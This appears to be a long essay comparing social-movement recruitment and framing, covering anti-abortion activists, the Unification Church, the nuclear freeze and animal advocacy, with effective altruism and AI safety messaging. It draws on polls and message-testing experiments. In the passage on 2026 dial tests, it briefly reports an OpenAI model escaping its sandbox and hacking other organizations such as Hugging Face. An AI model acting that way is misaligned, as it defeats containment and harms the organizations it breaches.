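The sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 anti-abortion activists in and around Minneapolis, Oklahoma City, Boston and Charleston, and also studied people who had never become active. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* recounts that many of the activists developed strong beliefs about abortion only after they started taking part in the movement, and that some had been pro-choice. According to Shields, in *The Accidental Activists*, only 13% of the activists, or about 11 people, were "self starters" whose convictions had led them to the movement.

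Munson, quoted by Lehigh University, also found that activism had changed the religious beliefs of a significant number of activists, and that religion had not been their original motivation.

The activists were recalling events from years earlier, and religious communities often value conversion stories, so some may have exaggerated how far their views had moved. Even so, the result weakens the charge of bait and switch, because someone who goes to an anti-abortion rally with a friend knows what the rally is for. If people can change their minds this much when nobody has hidden anything, the fact that 42% of EA Survey respondents said in 2019 that they had changed cause isn't evidence of concealment.

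The same result should make organisers a little uncomfortable. If people form their beliefs by taking part, whoever chooses what newcomers do and whom they do it with has a lot of influence over what they come to believe, even if every argument they hear is honest.

Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter registration project in Mississippi during which three civil rights workers were killed. He compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but never turned up. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. Since everyone had volunteered for the same cause, agreement with it couldn't explain much of why some went and others didn't.

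McAdam later sent questionnaires to 212 of the participants and 118 of the no-shows to learn how the summer had affected them. The two groups had looked alike in many respects on their application forms. In the resulting book, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he concluded that the events of the summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized the volunteers", many of whom took what they had learned into the more radical movements of the later 1960s. What they saw in Mississippi and the people they met there had made them ready to join causes beyond the one that first brought them.

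Including the no-shows makes this much better evidence than a survey of members alone. A panel study of effective altruists could make the same comparison by also following people who signed up for an introductory course but never came. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who turn up may already have more friends in the group, as McAdam's volunteers did, and might have changed their minds without the course.

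### When recruiters hide something

*Dramaturgy and Social Movements* (Benford and Hunt, 1992) describes an anti-apartheid rally at the University of Texas where protesters hid who had planned it but not what it was about. The rally was illegal, and the university could have banished the organisers from campus, so they wanted it to look like a spontaneous reaction to the arrest of other protesters. Benford had joined a line of gagged demonstrators when an organiser discreetly handed him a sheet that instructed participants to stress spontaneity and say that no groups were taking part as organisations.

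Recruiters for the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, sometimes hid the aim as well. They had an obvious motive, since an invitation to dinner was likely to work better if it didn't mention the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon. *The Unification Church* cites a survey from the late 1970s that asked just over a thousand Americans, all born between 1940 and 1952, how they felt about 155 people. Only 3% had not heard of Moon, and only 1% admired him, the lowest figure for anyone on the list. The Spectator (1984) adds that more respondents said they did not admire Moon than anyone else except the killer Charles Manson.

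Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, set out to test whether the church brainwashed its recruits, as many people believed. According to BRIN, an archive of statistics on religion in Britain, Barker's research in 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members, 217 people who had attended the church's workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend. Barker also observed workshops and interviewed people who had nearly joined. Most of those who attended never joined, which a study of members alone would have missed. This is hard to reconcile with brainwashing, which is supposed to overpower the will.

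*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a separate study of the church, followed newcomers through a 21-day series of workshops. Of every 100 who came to the first two-day workshop, 71 left when it ended, 20 left later and 9 joined. Those who stayed after the first two days already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its teaching than those who left.

The nine who joined and the 20 who left late accepted the church's teaching to the same degree and felt equally attached to the group, but those who joined had weaker personal ties outside it.

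Branches of the church differed. The branch at Boonville, California, had a reputation for systematic and fairly effective recruitment, and some British members thought their American counterparts were fanatics. Barker's results may therefore not apply well to Boonville.

Personal ties seem to matter in effective altruism too, since highly engaged members are much more likely than others to say that contact with other members drew them in. A student who has just moved to a new city may stay in a reading group partly because she has no other friends there yet. But she is only deciding whether to go to next week's meeting, and she can take up AI safety while keeping her flat, her job and her old friends. The church wanted many of its recruits to give up all three, and someone wavering in the third week of a residential workshop was under much more pressure than she is.

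### Disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

The closest historical parallel is the campaign against nuclear weapons, whose members also feared that a technology might kill everyone. Many peace groups had urged the United States or the Soviet Union to give up its weapons without waiting for the other. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed instead that both countries halt the arms race, in a way each could verify, and then begin to reverse it. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) recounts that Forsberg told activists that if they asked for a halt on both sides, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

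The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign grew very large. According to *Calling to Halt*, about 750,000 people, including trade unionists, Catholic bishops and Second World War veterans, marched through New York on 12 June 1982.

Forsberg recommended the freeze partly because the public would like it, but the campaign changed its actual demand as well as its wording, and it sincerely wanted what it asked for. Activists who preferred unilateral US disarmament could march for the freeze as a first step, and the proposal openly included the next step, reversing the arms race. A bishop who supported the freeze might have been surprised by some of his fellow marchers, but he would have known what the campaign wanted.

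Benford studied disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, for years as a participant and observer, and through interviews and documents. He found that they argued constantly. Some blamed the nuclear threat on moral decline and others on runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. Benford distinguished frame disputes, which are about the problem and its solution, from frame resonance disputes, which are about "how reality should be presented so as to maximize mobilization".

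Effective altruism's own documents contain both frame disputes and resonance disputes, and AI campaigners are now having both. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky's 2014 debate about the importance of the far future was a frame dispute, because they disagreed about what was true. Yudkowsky's argument a year later that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face was part of a resonance dispute. Only a resonance dispute is direct evidence that people considered telling the public something other than what they told each other, so a critic who finds an argument in an archive needs to check which kind it is.

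Benford concluded that the quarrels in Austin both harmed and helped the movement. One of the harder ones was over whether the Revolutionary Communist Party could join a peace pilgrimage to Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas. The organisers had spent two years building a respectable image with the local press and residents, and feared that communists would ruin it. But excluding the party would have conflicted with the coalition's belief in free speech. After a long debate, the organisers let the party take part and kept their distance from it. Benford and Hunt conclude more generally that activists risk looking like a fringe group if they ignore their audience and unprincipled if they keep adjusting to it.

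Some audiences couldn't be won over by a change of emphasis. Predictions of a catastrophe for everyone may not persuade people who think everyone else has had too easy a life. Activists in Austin held a barbecue in a poor neighbourhood to interest members of ethnic minorities in a march against nuclear missiles. A Black man who had come for the food told one of them that "a nuclear war is about the best thing that could happen to us", because it would finally put Black people on an equal footing with white people.

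Benford also found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They kept going by telling each other that they had a duty to act whether or not they would succeed. The finding concerns committed activists, so it doesn't show how a frightening message affects the public. But it suggests that the message that draws people into a movement warning of extinction may not be enough to keep them involved.

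The movement's public message changed again when the Cold War ended. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (1996) reports on a survey of American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992. Their emphasis had moved from agreements between the two superpowers, such as the freeze, towards cooperation among many countries. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a simpler explanation for this change than that the later aim had been the real one all along. Similarly, when 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025, one reason it gave was that AGI might arrive by 2030.

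### Smaller demands and radical wings

Some animal advocacy groups want to end animal farming altogether, but campaign in public for cage-free eggs or ask people to eat less meat. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports an experiment that gives an idea of how much support they would lose by leading with the full aim. Some participants read about an invented group that wanted better conditions on farms and lower meat consumption. Others read about one that wanted to end all human use of animals for food. Average support was 4.46 for the first group and 2.53 for the second.

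Participants then all read the same description of another group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations against the inhumane treatment of farm animals. The study tested whether a radical flank, meaning a more extreme group within the same movement, would make this moderate group more or less popular. The radical flank might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement.

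Two experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, separately varied the aims and tactics of one activist group and measured support for a second, moderate group. In the first experiment's radical-tactics version, activists blocked traffic and poured the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over meat delivery trucks, and some advocated violence against farmers. Reading about these tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. The second experiment, about climate groups, found a similar rise, from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. In both experiments, radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderate group.

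So a group that openly held an extreme aim lost a lot of support but didn't reduce support for the moderates. If this is also true of AI, an organisation that asks only for safety tests probably wouldn't lose much support because another openly demands a halt to AI development. It would still lose support if it made that demand itself.

Simpson and colleagues point out that the conditions of the experiment favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made a contrast easy to notice. Nobody told them that the groups were secretly allies, as a hostile politician or newspaper might. In effective altruism, the accepted and the controversial aims often belong to the same organisation, or to two that share a funder, so outsiders may have no separate moderate group to compare with the radical one.

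Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, which involved 485 people and a British campaign for sustainable university catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, which involved 455 people and an American campaign against fracking, a radical flank reduced support for the radicals, and the moderates' gain was not statistically significant, as Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* notes.

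A real protest also provides some evidence. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protest suggested that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation.

Experiments differ on whether extreme protest reduces support for the wider cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. The movements studied included animal rights and opposition to abortion. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics by one group didn't reduce people's willingness to eat less meat or their support for climate policies.

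### How far the parallels reach

These cases differ in how the first thing a newcomer encounters is related to what the movement wants in the end.

| Movement | What a newcomer may encounter first | Fuller aim | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion movement | An event with a friend | An end to legal abortion | The event openly serves the aim |
| Unification Church | A weekend workshop | A life devoted to the church | Recruiters sometimes hid it |
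| Nuclear freeze | A halt to the arms race by both superpowers | Disarmament | The halt is a first step |
| Animal advocacy | Cage-free eggs or less meat | An end to animal farming | The same animals benefit, though less |
| Effective altruism | Malaria nets | For many leaders, preventing a catastrophe from AI | Two causes that share a principle |

Someone might sign a petition for cage-free eggs and then discover that the organisers want to abolish egg farms. They want much more than she does for the same hens. She may feel misled, but the petition still does what she wanted. A donor might come to effective altruism for malaria nets and then find that most of the people around her work on AI, a different cause with different beneficiaries. Her past donations still bought nets, but her next year of volunteering may do nothing to fight malaria.

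The freeze and egg campaigns are therefore better models for an AI safety group that asks for mandatory testing but would prefer a halt. They are poor models for a donor who moves from malaria nets to AI. Munson's activists are closer to that donor, since many of them also arrived without the belief they later held, but they knew from the start which movement they were joining.

Movements also differ in how much they lose when outsiders notice that their public message doesn't match their aims or actions. Benford and Snow suggest that a frame persuades fewer people when a group's actions visibly contradict what it says, though they acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested this. They give the example of the Chinese students of 1989, who won over ordinary citizens partly because they behaved at Tiananmen Square as they had said they would. Their contrasting example is Operation Rescue,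 an anti-abortion group that claimed to be nonviolent but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition. Effective altruists ask people to trust their reasoning about where money and careers will do the most good. A recruit who decides that they weren't fully frank about their own priorities has reason to doubt their other advice too, including what they say about malaria.

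## Polls and experiments on which messages the public accepts

Leading with a popular cause helps a movement only if its other causes would put people off. Yudkowsky and Alexander both argued in 2015 against making existential risk the public face of effective altruism, because they assumed it would put people off. Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, later remarked that effective altruists had debated how to present their ideas almost entirely without data. It has since collected some, as have academics, pollsters and campaigners. The data support the assumption much better for longtermism than for AI.

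### Causes, names and slogans

In the first of three studies of the general public, Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 US adults short descriptions of eight causes and asked how much they would like a movement that promotes giving resources to each. The team wrote two descriptions of every cause, one meant to sound moderate and the other controversial. Each person saw one of the two at random for each cause, so about 700 people read each description.

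The moderate description of AI work was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing AI threats that could lead to human extinction. For global health, the moderate description mentioned healthcare and economic conditions, while the controversial one mentioned malaria nets and cash transfers. So the team put malaria nets, which critics describe as the movement's bait, in the version it expected people to like less.

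People generally preferred the moderate descriptions, but the size of the gap depended on the cause. It was large for farmed animals. Reducing suffering on factory farms was quite popular, while ending factory farming and campaigning against animal products was among the least popular descriptions. For pandemics, the wording made no visible difference, even though the controversial version mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. The gap for AI seems to have been somewhere in between.

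The pandemic result suggests that people aren't automatically put off by a cause because it involves everyone dying, though Rethink Priorities thought Covid might have made such talk sound less alarmist. The AI descriptions also differed in whether they offered a remedy, since only the moderate one mentioned research and regulation. If people liked the other one less, the reason may have been the lack of a remedy rather than the word "extinction".

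In the second study, Rethink Priorities split about 2,100 US adults into three groups, which rated the names of various ideas, their descriptions, or both. Most names scored lower than their descriptions, mainly because more people stayed neutral about terms they didn't understand. Longtermism scored badly in all three groups. When asked to pick their favourite and least favourite items, people chose longtermism most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite.

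Some names scored much better than others for similar work. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" scored just below "effective giving" when people saw the name alone. "Existential security" scored rather poorly, though its description covered nearly the same dangers as the one for "global catastrophic risk reduction".

In the third study, about 1,200 UK adults saw names with descriptions and rated them from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism and action on climate change scored about as well as effective giving.

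Rethink Priorities also converted these averages into a "probability of superiority", the chance that a randomly chosen person rates one item above another. It was about 78% for AI safety against longtermism and 61% for AI safety against effective giving, where 50% would mean that neither had an advantage. Ties usually count half for each side, so 78% could mean that 70 people in 100 prefer AI safety, 14 prefer longtermism and 16 rate them equally. The measure doesn't show how strongly people felt. British adults were on the whole mildly favourable even to longtermism, since its average of 4.75 was above the neutral midpoint of 4.

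Before publishing, the team set up prediction markets, in which people bet on the results. Traders gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety, and they also expected effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction. They were wrong both times, so it is a mistake to assume that charity is always the easier subject to open with.

It may not have been a mistake in 2012, however. ChatGPT came out ten years later, and a volunteer at a university fair who talked about dangerous AI before then might well have confused people. Rethink Priorities had also tested messages on educated members of the public during the Covid pandemic, and AI risk didn't do especially well. One of the best messages was that your children or grandchildren could face a catastrophe. People seem to care about the future when it includes their grandchildren, but not when asked to think about the next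 few thousand years.

Saying that you like a cause also takes no effort. When the team asked the British sample which topic they would most like to learn about, global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness did relatively poorly on this question, although people liked it about as much as AI safety. Each person had also rated every item, which encourages comparisons that a student reading a single poster would not make. The team said that showing each person only one item would better indicate how many people would become interested.

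In 2025 Rethink Priorities tested slogans that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering. Among 1,453 US adults, slogans that included "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's 2015 book, inspired less support and curiosity than the alternatives. The team then tested pairs of slogans that differed only in that phrase on another 1,006 people. "An evidence based way to do the most good" beat "An evidence based way to do good better", and the phrase also lost in a second pair. Whether the Centre called effective altruism a philosophy, a movement or a research field made little difference.

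One reader objected that "the most good" was the wrong goal for the movement, even if it tested well. Another suspected that the humbler phrase had helped keep committed members from burning out. The team replied that it had compared only slogans that were already accurate enough to use. Neither phrase tells a newcomer anything about AI, so a group could adopt the winning slogan and still face the same complaints about selective emphasis.

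### Jobs, children and extinction

People can support AI safety as a cause without being moved by a warning that AI could kill everyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared such warnings with messages about more familiar worries. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

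The study used best-worst scaling, also known as MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme about ten times. Unlike a rating scale, this method prevents people from giving every message the same high score.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored very well. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the phrasing. Existential risk had the lowest average. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one message, in which someone said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

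Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, although the paper's summary says it did worst "across all demographics". It came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, whom a student group is trying to recruit.

A ranking of this kind can't show how many people would act. If the best of the 18 messages would persuade 40 people in 100 to sign a petition, the worst might persuade 38 or only two. The survey would give identical scores in both cases as long as people's rankings were the same. But a campaigner would gain almost nothing by avoiding the worst message if it persuaded 38 people, and a great deal if it persuaded two.

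Other figures in the paper suggest the gap may be smaller than it looks from the ranking. In polling by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, 57% of people in five countries were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Someone can worry about both and still choose the jobs message when asked to pick one. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. So even the top-ranked jobs theme may not be very good at getting people to write to a politician.

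Advocates wrote the study, including one who works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and another who works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they want campaigners to use everyday harms to build support for measures, such as safety testing and independent audits, that could also reduce that risk. They would presumably have been happy to find that people responded well to messages about extinction, which counts in favour of the result. But they also had a strategy to recommend, and they tested only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of the possible messages.

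They also offer psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take more interest in things they can relate to their own lives. These findings are established in other fields, but the authors acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the findings explain reactions to AI.

### When people hear about extinction

Another worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. If so, a campaigner who cares about both would have a reason to keep quiet about extinction, however popular that message is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential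 threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase could easily have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

The evidence on immediate harms is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms such as bias and misinformation would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as critics of extinction talk would predict. The result was of borderline statistical significance after the adjustment, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.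 The experiments therefore show no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, though a handful of headlines is weak exposure compared with years of news coverage.

In all conditions of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, which fits the Seismic ranking. Unlike Seismic, Hoes and Gilardi also measured how a message about extinction affects its readers. It made them a little more worried about extinction without reliably making them less worried about anything else. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether the message made readers think less of whoever was warning them, which an organisation choosing its public message would most like to know.

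An event at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to how people actually encounter the argument. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees on arrival and again at the end. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming nobody did much to restrain the companies developing it.

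Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one.

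The book's title made the subject clear, and people put off by it stayed away. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement.

About 180 people came, and 40 of them filled in only the first questionnaire. Some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The survey shows that an open argument about extinction can persuade some people who are willing to hear it, but not how many people would be willing.

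Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test with a less friendly audience. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show which moments they like. In July and August 2026, the research firm ran sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then raised the possibility that people could use AI to do catastrophic harm, or that AI could threaten humanity on its own, and ended with a list of proposed regulations.

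In the first round, the script's section on catastrophe cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them, and some brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without thinking the comparison made the danger silly.

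Engagious says the incident had a sizable effect, and it probably does explain much of the difference in reactions. But the second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with one that AI is dehumanising. Different focus groups can also react differently to the same words. The sessions can't show that starting with jobs and children helped, because no group heard about catastrophe first.

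Participants in the first round supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those regulations may therefore not need to mention extinction. Mentioning it is also less risky, because people who reject that part of the argument may support the regulations anyway.

The order of the script resembles staged disclosure, but the audience heard everything in one sitting, before anyone asked for their support.

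### How worried the public already is

Many people no longer need much persuading that AI might be dangerous. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. About 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a smaller survey from late 2024 in which 36% were concerned about this. YouGov found that concern rose again after March 2025.

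Most of the clear change since 2023 has been among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, so extinction was not a distinctly left-wing concern then. It may be becoming one, which would matter to an organisation that needs votes from both parties.

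Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Nearly all of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share was 52% again in 2026.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) presents this result alongside five surveys of general attitudes to AI, all of which found more people negative than positive.

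The polls that found 46% of people worried about extinction in 2023 and 73% in 2026 asked very different questions, so they don't show that worry rose. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance of disaster could reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while doubting that it will end the human race. "Concerned" can also refer either to how likely something is or to how bad it would be. The same month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents to another poll saw at least a moderate risk. Far fewer people call extinction likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June did so.

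| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

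The pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, while YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take part. Roser left such opt-in surveys out of the comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. Hoes and Gilardi also used opt-in respondents, as did Rethink Priorities in its tests of slogans. Opt-in recruitment is less of a problem for experiments than for estimates of how many people hold an opinion, because a careless respondent is equally likely to end up in any experimental group.

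Even people who agree that AI threatens human survival may not have the same threat in mind as the AI safety movement. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many researchers in the movement worry most about losing control of AI. A campaigner who talks only of "threats to humanity" can therefore win agreement from someone who is imagining terrorists using AI. This is strategic ambiguity if the campaigner intends it, even though the message is openly about extinction.

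Support for strong measures is high. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When offered four options on the pace of development, 47% preferred to slow it down and 30% to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Mandatory testing is therefore close to public opinion, but an organisation that wants a complete halt would do better to explain its reasons than to assume that worried people already agree.

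People also don't necessarily vote on what they worry about. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list, while only about 2% thought it was likely and included AI. So roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction was likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the share among all voters.

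Perhaps many respondents answered without much thought, or believe that voting can't change the outcome. Some may expect extinction in 200 years and find the rent more urgent. Getting people to agree that AI could end humanity doesn't seem to be enough to make them act on it. This is a better argument for talking about jobs and children than the claim that talk of extinction scares people away.

### The test that is missing

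These studies measure how people first react to a message. None measures what happens when those people learn that the organisation behind it had a different priority all along, which is when critics of selective emphasis say the damage occurs. Zabel had the impression that recruits tended to be disappointed, but that can't show how many were or what they did next.

An experiment could use Northfield Giving, the invented charity that spends most of its money on AI research. Researchers would show half the participants the existing leaflet, which is almost entirely about nets. The other half would see the same leaflet with the sentence "Most of our money goes to research on making AI safe" added near the top. The researchers would then ask everyone whether they wanted to join the mailing list or donate part of their participation payment, since a real choice is more informative than a rating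 out of seven.

A few weeks later, the researchers would send both groups the charity's accounts and ask how much people trusted Northfield, whether they wanted to stay on the list, and whether they believed what it said about malaria. By then both groups would know the same facts, so if the people who had received the original leaflet trusted Northfield less, it would be because they had learned about the AI research late, not simply because they disliked it. As in a panel study, the researchers would have to keep surveying everyone, including those who never joined the list.

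The results could favour either leaflet. Suppose 40 of every 100 people join after reading the original leaflet and 30 join after reading the franker one, and nobody in the franker group leaves later. The original leaflet loses its advantage once ten of its 40 recruits leave. If only half of the 40 learn where the money goes, more than half of those who learn would have to leave before Northfield ended up with fewer supporters than with the franker one. If all 40 learn, just over a quarter would have to leave.

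Northfield would also want to know who should tell people about the AI research. They may not mind hearing about it from the charity in its second newsletter, but may react very differently to reading about it in a newspaper under a headline about bait and switch. The researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one or the other. They should also ask about other charities, because a donor who feels misled by Northfield may become suspicious of the next leaflet about malaria nets, whoever sends it. Northfield could not detect this harm to other charities from its own membership figures.

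## What AI safety campaigns have told the public since 2023

In 2015 Yudkowsky argued that existential risk couldn't be the public face of effective altruism. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, made extinction its whole public message in a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but Meta's leaders didn't sign.

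The organisers gave the public and their supporters much the same reason for the statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement for effective altruists, says the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a summary of the *New York Times* report, calls the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

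The signatories were open about their fear but didn't say what anyone should do about the risk. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was brief so that experts who disagreed on specifics could unite behind it. Sam Altman could sign it and go on building more powerful systems at OpenAI, and someone who wanted a government to stop him could sign it too. Later campaigns had to make specific demands, and they disagreed about how much of their aim to tell the public.

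### Saying it plainly

By 2024 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had made policy and communications a higher priority than technical research. That year it published a communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down". The strategy's objective was to convince the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide.

Advisers had told MIRI's communications team to be more diplomatic to save its credibility. The team refused for three reasons. Plenty of organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, so there was room for one that didn't. The team also believed that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Above all, MIRI thought that the usual political bargaining would leave a bill too weak to prevent extinction, and that legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that otherwise everyone would die, including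 their children. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

MIRI also claimed that many people at the pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version of the message". Critics make almost exactly the same charge, and MIRI has worked beside these people for years. But MIRI named nobody, and it had an interest in presenting itself as the candid alternative.

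Even MIRI's strategy was somewhat selective in what it emphasized. MIRI explained in a footnote that it wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, once someone knows how to do it safely, and thinks that never building it would be tragic. The strategy also included a milder request, that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch" so they could halt AI development later if they decided to.

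The 2024 plan included a short book for general audiences and an online reference for the complexity that the book would leave out. The book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in 2025. It puts its most controversial conclusion on the cover, whereas an introductory course reaches AI in week six. The title reflects what Yudkowsky and Soares believe but is a poor guide to what the wider movement believes, since the 2023 signatories had agreed only that there was a risk.

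MIRI acknowledged that it was hard to measure how well books, podcasts and interviews worked. It left protests to other groups, such as PauseAI, which is named after its demand. ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that began lobbying British lawmakers in December 2024, has more measurable results. It tells donors and supporters that its mission is to avert extinction by preventing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI (2026) reports that, with fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries "without mincing words" by March 2026. It also reports that its work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and that people had used its website to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers.

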